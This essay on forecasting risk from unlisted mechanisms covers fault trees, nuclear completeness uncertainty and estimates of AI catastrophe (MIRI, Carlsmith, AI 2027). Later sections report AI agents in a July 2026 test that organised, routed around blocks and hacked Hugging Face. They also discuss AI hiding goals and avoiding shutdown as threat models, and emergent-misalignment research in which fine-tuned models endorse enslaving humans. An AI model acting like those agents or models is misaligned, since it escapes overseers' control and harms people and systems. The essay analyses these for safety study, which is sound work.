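| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battery | 26 | 43 | 41 | 48 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | 10 | 23 |
| Other engine problems | 8 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39 | not shown | 38 | not shown |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 6 | 22 |

Cutting three branches from a diagram doesn't change why cars break down, so the students who saw the short diagram should have put 47% on "all other problems", but they put 14%. Most of the missing probability went to the battery and the fuel system. In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

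The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability to "all other problems", compared with 16% for the students, so Slovic and colleagues seem a little harsh in calling the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. However, the groups of mechanics were small (13 and 16 people). *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by a shortened diagram, but still did not correct for it fully.

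Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations. The main one was that people don't think of causes they aren't shown. Ambiguity added to the effect, because some causes fit under more than one heading. Someone who thinks of a bad electrical connection might reasonably count it under the battery if the diagram has no branch for the starting system. So the experiment somewhat overstates how much people forget.

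### Describing a possibility in parts

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation for such results, which is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers the same deaths as "death from an accident", but people usually give the longer description a higher probability. They called listing specific cases in this way *unpacking*. Unpacking a possibility raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternatives lowers it.

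*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) reports a test of this on doctors. Fifty-nine hospital doctors at Stanford read a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% among two named diagnoses and "none of the above", which got 50% on average. The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. Those three and "none of the above" together got 69%, although they covered the same illnesses as "none of the above" on the shorter list. Gastroenteritis got 31% on the shorter list and 16% on the longer one.

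In a second test, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of only one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying later within a year, living between one and ten years, or living more than ten years. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the averages add up to 164%.

The estimates added up to almost 100% when there were only two possibilities. One group of medical students in Toronto gave a patient a 78% chance of surviving his stay in hospital, and another group gave the same patient a 21% chance of dying there, for a total of 99%. Redelmeier and colleagues therefore advise doctors to break up broad categories and to compare possibilities described in similar detail.

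That advice agrees with dividing the residual category in advance, but Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, found that naming untypical examples can lower an estimate. They described a girl who loves playing with her stuffed animals, then asked some students how likely it was that she hated some types of pets, and others how likely it was that she hated "horses or some other types of pets". Across all such questions, naming an untypical example lowered the average estimate from 56% to 45%. Naming a typical one, such as tarantulas, made almost no difference.

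The experiment used only a few questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But it suggests that a forecaster who lists far-fetched mechanisms under the "other" entry could give that entry less probability than before. Dividing the entry into plain, exhaustive parts, such as the ways a disease can spread, seems safer.

### Adding up a list

Analysts often estimate the risk of a disaster by listing the ways it could happen, giving each a probability and adding the probabilities. If they give too much probability to the listed mechanisms and too little to the unlisted ones, the total can be too high or too low, depending on which error is larger.

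Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 8% over ten years. An analyst doubles the probability of every mechanism on her list, because each has a vivid story, and gives unlisted mechanisms a quarter of what they deserve. Her total depends on how much of the risk she has managed to list:

| True chance from listed mechanisms | True chance from unlisted mechanisms | Her figure for listed | Her figure for unlisted | Her total |
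| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | 2% | 12% | 0.5% | 12.5% |
| 2% | 6% | 4% | 1.5% | 5.5% |

She has the same habits in both rows, but overestimates the danger in one and underestimates it in the other. If her list happened to cover about 43% of the true risk, the two errors would cancel and her total would be right. She would still spend too much on mechanism-specific measures, because she would attribute 86% of the danger to mechanisms on her list.

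A forecast with a long list of frightening scenarios is therefore not necessarily too high, and one with an incomplete list is not necessarily too low. Both errors do occur, since the doctors in Tel Aviv gave estimates that were too high and the people with shortened fault trees gave estimates that were too low.

One way to allow for unlisted mechanisms is to estimate the total probability of failure from past cases instead of from the list. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir first fills, and that engineers typically did not calculate a failure probability for new dams. Suppose engineers list every mechanism they can think of for a new dam and get a total of 1 in 3,000. Unless they can explain why their dam is ten times safer than average, they should keep the estimate of 1 in 300 and assign the other nine-tenths of that probability to causes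 they haven't listed or have underestimated.

This requires a record of similar cases, which exists for dams but not for most catastrophes. The engineers may also have good reasons to think their dam is better than average, but they should be suspicious of such reasons. The Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, and a congressional committee blamed engineers who were certain they had solved the problems that came up during construction.

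### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has made a related argument about science as a whole, most fully in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). It goes roughly like this:

1. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals. This works only if the true theory is among the ones they considered.
2. In the past, scientists repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted the evidence they had, and later scientists accepted some of those alternatives.
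3. Today's scientists are probably in the same position with at least some of their fundamental theories.

One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, in which organs shed tiny particles that parents pass on to their children. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered another explanation, that parents and children resemble each other because both grow from the same inherited material.

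A main reply is that the past is a poor guide here. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach points out that science has grown exponentially, so most scientific work is recent, and the most successful theories have remained stable while it was done. A modern theory has survived scrutiny by thousands of people who would like to replace it, far more than the few colleagues Darwin had. Stanford answers that modern peer review and funding also discourage scientists from pursuing unusual ideas.

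The ozone hole partly supports both sides, because researchers in a large field missed the reactions that mattered most, but worked out most of the chemistry within about two years of learning about the hole. Fahrbach's reply is stronger for theories that scientists have tested for decades than for forecasts of something that has never happened. People planning precautions can't wait for the disaster to draw their attention to the missing mechanism.

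The dispute suggests what the probability left for unlisted mechanisms should depend on, but doesn't give a number. In 2015 Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger argued that if scientists have searched hard for alternatives to a theory and found none, this is some evidence that few exist. By the same reasoning, we can leave less probability for unlisted mechanisms when many people have looked for them and had the means to find them. Ozone chemists before 1985 largely lacked the means, so their not knowing of another mechanism was only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

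### When the argument behind an estimate is wrong

A missing mechanism is one of several ways in which a risk calculation can be wrong. Others are a false theory and a slip in the arithmetic. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a correction for all of them in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were writing partly about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Their formula is:

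P(disaster) = P(disaster, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a 1 in a billion chance of causing a disaster. Experts find no mistake, but about 1 in 1,000 arguments of this quality has a serious flaw. If this one does, the physicists would put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 0.001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 10 million, to the total risk, and the possibility that the argument is sound contributes about 1 in a billion. The total is about a hundred times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

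The correction matters much less for larger risks. If the calculation had given 1 in 100 and the other figures stayed the same, the correction would hardly change that estimate. So the formula is mainly a reason to distrust extremely small estimates.

The 1954 hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo shows how such a flaw can arise. The designers expected an explosion of roughly 5 or 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that the lithium-7 in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, but it produced a great deal of extra fuel.

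The formula's weak point is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, because the calculation that might have supplied that number is the one in doubt. A critic who puts the chance at 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 10,000 gets a total of about 1 in 10,000, and could condemn almost any experiment the same way. A flawed argument can also overstate a risk. The sensible figure is the probability people would have assigned if nobody had made the argument, and they need reasons for that figure too.

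A second argument for safety helps a lot if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total probability of catastrophe falls back to about 1.1 in a billion. But arguments that share an assumption are not independent. Two ozone models that both left out surface reactions, for example, would both have been wrong even though they agreed.

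### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem longer than almost anyone. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which used fault trees to estimate the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Three years later, the Lewis Committee reviewed the study and wrote that "we are certain that the error bands are understated", though it could not say by how much. The committee's reasons, as Slovic and colleagues quote them, include too little data and poor statistics, which would have been problems even if the study had listed every possible accident.

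A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, also in 1975, damaged all five of a reactor's emergency cooling systems. Engineers had thought of the systems as independent, but the electrical cables for all five ran close together. An analyst who gave each system a 1 in 100 chance of failing and multiplied those chances would have put the chance of losing all five at 1 in 10 billion.

The Commission's current guidance, NUREG-1855, separates three kinds of uncertainty in a risk model. The first is about the value of a number, such as how often a pump fails, and the second is about how to model a process. The third, *completeness uncertainty*, is about what the model leaves out, and the guidance treats known and unknown omissions differently.

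For a known omission, such as a type of flood missing from the model, analysts can extend the model or make a deliberately pessimistic estimate. If the flood would happen at most once in 10 million years, they can assume it always melts the core and show that it still adds very little to the total risk of a core melt. Otherwise, the plant's owner can avoid decisions that depend on the missing part.

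Nobody can do this for an unknown omission, and the Commission relies on general measures rather than asking analysts to invent a probability. An owner who uses a risk model to justify a change to a plant must show that the calculated risk stays low and that the plant keeps its safety margins and *defence in depth*, meaning several layers of protection that don't all depend on the same thing. The owner must then monitor the effects of the change.

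The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is a good argument for this approach. The operators repeatedly misdiagnosed the problem and cut back the emergency cooling when the reactor needed it, and about half the core melted. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks of cooling water as dangerous, but its model largely left out operators making a leak worse by mistake. The containment building still kept in nearly all the radioactive material. Fukushima in 2011 is the counterexample, because one tsunami knocked out most of the backup power and so disabled several layers of protection at once.

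Core melts are too rare to show how often accidents follow unlisted paths, so the Commission also studies *precursors*, incidents that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. The first such study, by Minarick and Kukielka in 1982, covered American reactors from 1969 to 1979. It estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 34 times the rate in the Reactor Safety Study. The industry disputed the estimate as much too high. The gap also includes both mechanisms that the Reactor Safety Study missed and ones that it listed but underestimated.

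In later reviews, the Commission's staff compared precursors with the risk models of the plants where they happened. Most matched a combination of failures already in the model, but a substantial minority involved a starting event or a type of failure that the model did not include. This suggests that 1 or 2% would be too little to leave for unlisted mechanisms, even in an industry that has been improving its lists for decades. However, the share of precursors missing from the models can't be taken as the share of risk they miss, because some precursors came much closer to an accident than others.

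## What this means for specific accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe

Nuclear engineers can check their lists of possible accidents against decades of incidents at real plants. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so forecasters have to use other methods. Some predict the outcome but decline to say how it will happen. Others break the path to catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities, or describe one possible future in detail.

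### Predicting the outcome without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI far more intelligent than people would develop goals nobody intended and easily win the resulting conflict with humanity. They compare this conflict to a chess game between a modern program and one of the best human players. A spectator can be sure the program will win without being able to guess its next move.

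Yudkowsky's airport analogy uses the same logic, which his earlier essay *Belief in Intelligence* also applies to chess. Predicting that the world champion Garry Kasparov will beat a weaker grandmaster is a real forecast, because a draw or a loss would count against it. It requires knowing that Kasparov is trying to win and is good enough to do so.

Nobody knows what goal a future AI would have, and MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay from the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, calls guessing it in advance hopeless. Its argument relies instead on the point Omohundro made in 2007, that resources help with almost any goal. An AI seeking them would come into conflict with people. The forecast therefore depends on three claims:

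1. The AI keeps pursuing its goal when people put obstacles in its way.
2. Nearly every goal it might have would be disastrous for people.
3. It is capable enough to win, given what each side starts with.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. For all three claims to be true with a probability of 90%, each must have a probability of about 97% given the ones before it, assuming these probabilities are equal. The book's website says the title is not meant to express complete certainty, but it still calls extinction overwhelmingly the more likely result.

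Some evidence supports the first claim. Stockfish, a leading chess program, changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them, and the agents in the July 2026 break-in found new routes when OpenAI closed old ones. The book uses "wanting" to mean this kind of behaviour, as a passage quoted in Lawfare shows, so pointing out that a program has no feelings doesn't refute the claim. But some of the July agents gave up their own chances on the test to help the group, which doesn't fit the argument's description of an AI steadily pursuing one goal.

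The chess comparison is weakest for the third claim, because a large enough advantage in resources can outweigh a huge difference in skill. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur player, describes playing ten games against Stockfish, which started each game without its queen, and losing only one.

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the book, similarly argues that outside chess, governments and companies already control most of the resources, and much of what an AI would need to know is hidden or takes slow experiments to find out. It adds that people could get help from other AI systems, as a chess player could by copying a second program's moves. MIRI replies that the real world offers far more ways to attack than a chessboard does, that an AI could prepare in secret, and that only one of its attempts would need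 to succeed.

The proposal to use other AI systems for defence is less reassuring after July 2026, when few of the agents on the message board refused to join the attack. But most of them were copies of a single model, so this doesn't show that a separate, better-guarded system would do the same.

September 11 is the closest of the six cases to the chess comparison. American officials knew that al Qaeda wanted to kill Americans and could do so. They correctly expected an attack soon but didn't know the method. Before October 7, Israeli officers had the attack plan in writing but misjudged both what Hamas wanted and what it could do. A forecast of an outcome is sound when there is good evidence of what the adversary wants and what it can do. For a superintelligent AI, claims about both are still theoretical.

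The economists who feared a dollar crisis also had a plausible general argument for an event without a close precedent, and the crisis did not happen. The lack of a close precedent is a reason to stay well short of certain about an argument's conclusion, though it doesn't refute the argument.

Outcome forecasts are also hard to test early because they specify no intermediate steps. MIRI adds that an AI's good behaviour when it has no chance of seizing power is weak evidence of what it would do if it had one. That may be right, but if bad behaviour in a test raises our estimate of the chance of catastrophe, good behaviour must lower it, if only slightly.

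### Multiplying the steps

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) specifies the steps. Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that humanity permanently loses control to AI by 2070. The report is about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with more power. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

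| Step | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
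| The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in what humanity's future could be worth | 95% |

Multiplied together, the probabilities for the steps come to about 5%. Carlsmith warned that this figure was unstable. Low and high guesses for the steps gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

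The shuttle tile study also multiplied the probabilities of steps, and it did not cover the carbon panels. Carlsmith's chain can likewise leave out routes to the same end, so he calls his total a lower bound. A company might deploy a dangerous system by accident, somebody might build one out of curiosity, or a system without all three abilities might still seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

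That addition is a residual category, and it makes up 16 to 28% of the enlarged total. In his review of Carlsmith's report, Eli Lifland estimates 30% from the same six steps and 35 to 40% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way, which leaves 14 to 25% of the total for everything outside those steps. Lifland's category is broader, since Carlsmith's covers only AI that seeks power. Both shares are guesses, but they seem more sensible than 1 or 2%, given how many incidents at nuclear plants involved something missing from the risk models.

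Splitting the argument into a chain of steps may also make the total too low. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thinks even his own much higher figure suffers from the "multi-stage fallacy". People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so each extra step pulls the product down. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five steps would raise his total to 12%, more than double his actual figure.

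Lifland adds that the steps lead readers to ask whether a single AI system would take over, although humanity is safe only if no developer ever deploys one that would. If each of ten developers independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 65%.

Carlsmith had anticipated part of this. He regrouped the argument into three steps and again got about 5%, though he admitted he was used to his original numbers by then. He also pointed out that a single overall guess can hide that several things all have to happen. MIRI's forecast is an example, since it depends on several claims all being true.

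The three-step version is useful because Soares filled in his own numbers:

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| Power-seeking systems in use cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | 77% |

Carlsmith and Soares hardly disagree about the first step. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's figure for that step alone, his total probability of catastrophe would rise only to 6%, compared with 12% for the second step alone and 22% for the third. So evidence about whether people could contain an AI that seeks power would do more to settle this dispute than evidence about when such systems will arrive. A chain of probabilities is probably more useful for showing where two people disagree than for producing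 a total.

A chain of probabilities is also easy to update. AI agents in July 2026 could plan over many steps and hack a real company, so 65% for the first step now looks low. But even raising it to 100% would bring Carlsmith's original six-step total to only about 8%.

### Telling one story in detail

*AI 2027*, which a small research group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is far more specific. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its AI takes over the work of programmers and then of AI researchers, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In one of its two endings, misaligned AI kills humanity.

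A scenario as detailed as *AI 2027* is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it made only 20 claims, and each had a 90% chance of being right if the earlier ones were right, the chance that all were right would be 12%. People also tend to find vivid stories more probable than they are. But a scenario can be useful without being entirely right. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) argues for sorting AI predictions into types before judging them, and a scenario has a different purpose from a flat prediction. *AI 2027* serves as a yardstick for its authors, who check how far the world has moved along the path it describes and adjust their forecasts.

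In February 2026 they published the first check, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Some of the results were:

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| AI scores 85% on a leading test of software repairs by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| The leading company has annual revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI reached this by October |
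| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Zero to two months |

Overall, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the story, while most of the story's qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that speed, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Because they expected growth in computing power to slow, they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

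The 65% figure depends on how the AI Futures Project combined its grades. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so it averaged by category to keep those from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%. An error in a published graph also affected one grade. The length of programming task that AI could handle grew at 66% of the pace shown in the graph, but slightly faster than the model behind the graph predicted. The AI Futures Project also told a reader that its grade for how much AI speeds up research was arguably too harsh, because new evidence had shown that it had overestimated the starting point.

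The authors graded their own predictions, but they published their numbers and acknowledged which predictions were easy. For example, their description of how companies write rules for their models was already true when they wrote it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had written a scenario in 2021 that later read like a "basically reasonable history" of the next few years. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so this is not an independent judgement.

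These grades mostly cover the story's early steps. As with the tile study, the later steps remain untested. Nobody can yet grade the claim that an AI would hide its goals from its developers until it was strong enough to act on them. The story also included the prediction that training an AI to write code and use the web would make it a good hacker. In February its authors were unsure how well AI could hack by itself, and five months later the agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face without human help.

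The error about the leading company's advantage matters because it affects which precautions would work. If one company were clearly ahead, a government could slow the most dangerous work by dealing with that company alone. If several companies are within two months of each other, stopping one achieves little, so precautions have to cover all of them.

### Are such probabilities good enough for policy?

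The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory. Human extinction by AI has neither, so they consider the estimates personal judgements that look more scientific than they are.

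The spread of the estimates supports them. Carlsmith and Soares assessed the same three steps and got 5% and 77%. MIRI quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as saying once that a 10% chance within 20 years was a reasonable number to give governments, and another time that the risk was really more than 50%. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, put it between 10% and 90%. A good record on short-term questions doesn't show who is right either, because someone can forecast test scores and revenues well and still be badly wrong about extinction.

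Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary or would make things worse. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities make forecasters accountable. Metaculus has an obvious interest in that argument, but the 1976 swine influenza case supports it, since the advisers did not state their probabilities.

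Refusing to estimate a risk also doesn't keep numbers out of policy. Britain's planners assumed 200 deaths from a new disease like SARS, even though their own advisers had declined to estimate its impact. A government that spends nothing on a risk is acting as if the risk were close to zero, even if no one has estimated it.

Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about decisions that depend on the exact level of risk. A policy that makes sense at 77% but not at 5% needs better evidence than an estimate made by multiplying guesses. They advise governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk turns out to be negligible. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's 5% can agree with much of that. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk lowers it by half a percentage point on Carlsmith's figures and by nearly eight points on Soares's.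 If a half-point reduction would justify the measure, the government can adopt it without settling which estimate is right.

### A surprise in the laboratory

Researchers can sometimes measure how surprising a result is. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or power. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis, or gave dangerous advice. On eight questions selected to show the effect, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

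Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising each result would be on a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. They did not know which results were real, so hindsight bias could not make the findings look obvious. But they rated surprise instead of giving probabilities, so we can't calculate a logarithmic score for them.

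Later work suggests that the effect is not peculiar to one model or to code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports did the same to models from three other families. It also distinguishes the effect from an ordinary *jailbreak*, in which a user gets a model to drop its restrictions. A model with emergent misalignment may still refuse a direct request for something harmful. In October 2026 *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reported misaligned answers to questions outside the training topic at these rates:

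| Training data | Misaligned answers out of 1,344 | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | 360 | 26.8% |
| Finance | 464 | 34.5% |
| Sports | 367 | 27.3% |

The experiments used different models and questions, so these rates can't be compared directly with the 20% in the first one.

AI safety researchers had warned for years that training could produce a misaligned model, but few expected that training on bad advice about sports could do it. This mechanism counts as new because knowing about it would change the precautions developers take. A developer who screens training data for instructions on making weapons would let the sports advice through. Testing a model's behaviour on a wide range of unrelated questions after every round of training would catch the problem whatever its cause.

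Researchers are still working out what causes emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but varying from question to question, and reports that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds up, developers might be able to identify in advance some of the questions likely to draw misaligned answers. All of this evidence comes from experiments designed to produce bad behaviour, and nobody has shown that the mechanism would cause a catastrophe.

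### What company safety frameworks cover

The largest AI companies have written *safety frameworks*, policies that set out which dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. Most thresholds come from named threat models, such as an AI helping someone make a biological weapon. These thresholds affect what companies do. AI Futures Project notes that in 2025 OpenAI raised its rating for biological risk to "High" and Anthropic moved to a stricter level called ASL-3. MIRI reports that Anthropic associates the next level, ASL-4, with AI that could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely.

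OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracked three kinds of AI ability: biological and chemical, hacking, and self-improvement. A second list named abilities OpenAI wanted to study further, including working alone for long periods, hiding abilities during tests and undermining safeguards. This second list resembles a partly divided residual category, because it names broad kinds of trouble without committing to one path to catastrophe.

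Naming threats tells testers what to look for, but a framework like this can miss harm in at least three ways:

- **Harm before release.** The 2025 version required safeguards before release for models rated "High", and during development only for a higher rating, "Critical". The July 2026 break-in began in a test, and nearly all the agents involved were copies of a model that OpenAI never planned to release.
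- **Harm from many agents together.** A test of one agent working alone would not have revealed that 1,200 of them could organise themselves on a message board.
- **Harm from what a model tries to do.** Thresholds mostly measure ability. In emergent misalignment, the model may be no more capable than before, but it behaves differently.

AIG's default model, which ignored demands for cash, had the same kind of gap.

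### Specific and general measures

Frameworks are only some of the precautions now in use or under discussion. The table sorts several of them by how much they depend on the mechanism:

| Measure | Type | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training models to refuse questions about biological weapons | Mechanism-specific | Does nothing about other kinds of harm |
| Guarding the answers to tests | Mechanism-specific | The agents in July 2026 already had the answers |
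| Teaching staff to resist persuasion by an AI | Mechanism-specific | No human let those agents out |
| Reporting incidents | General | Works only if somebody notices and the first incident is survivable |
| Investigation by outsiders | General | Comes afterwards and depends on access |
| Releasing a model to a few users first | General | Does not cover harm before release |
| Being able to pause development or shut systems down | General | Somebody has to decide to use it in time |

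Outside investigation of the July 2026 break-in was useful because it corrected OpenAI's first account of the agents' motive, and therefore also corrected the choice of precautions.

Carlsmith explains how general measures of this kind could prevent a catastrophe without anyone predicting its path. If AI systems stole money or seized infrastructure, people could contain the damage, and companies and governments could then change their rules. Nuclear accidents similarly led to tighter limits on nuclear power, perhaps tighter than was sensible. But he thinks the process could fail if AI improves too fast for people to learn from each incident, if safer methods put careful companies too far behind their competitors, or if misaligned systems behave well until acting openly is worth the risk.

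MIRI considers the last possibility so likely that it does not want to rely on learning from mistakes at all. It proposes an "off switch" for advanced AI development. Governments would track the necessary hardware, confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance who can order a shutdown and how. MIRI points out that this would also help in smaller emergencies, such as AI agents stuck in a loop and flooding the internet with traffic.

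A halt to AI development would act on the cause shared by many mechanisms, as cutting CFCs did. It would also require a far greater sacrifice, because people could replace spray-can propellants more easily than they could give up the benefits of better AI. Building the ability to pause is a smaller commitment than pausing, just as making the swine flu vaccine in 1976 was a smaller commitment than injecting it. But that ability is useless unless people believe a warning in time, which Israel failed to do before the October 7 attack.

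An invented example shows what it costs to rely on one kind of measure. Suppose mechanism-specific measures prevent 90% of the harm from listed mechanisms and none of the rest, while general measures prevent 30% of all harm:

| Share of the risk from listed mechanisms | Cut by specific measures alone | Cut by general measures alone | Cut by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 54% | 30% | 68% |
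| 20% | 18% | 30% | 43% |

If forecasters have listed most of the risk, general measures alone leave people exposed to harm that someone already knew how to prevent. At the Richmond refinery, for example, inspectors already knew about the corrosion. If forecasters have listed only a small part of the risk, specific measures alone reduce it little, and a company that passes all its own tests may think it is much safer than it is. In the first row, unlisted mechanisms account for 87% of the risk that remains with both kinds of measure in place, so the next precaution should probably be a general one.

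The two kinds also depend on each other. Monitoring software works for many forms of misconduct, but somebody has to decide what it checks for. Developing Covid-19 vaccines quickly took both a general method and earlier research on particular coronaviruses.
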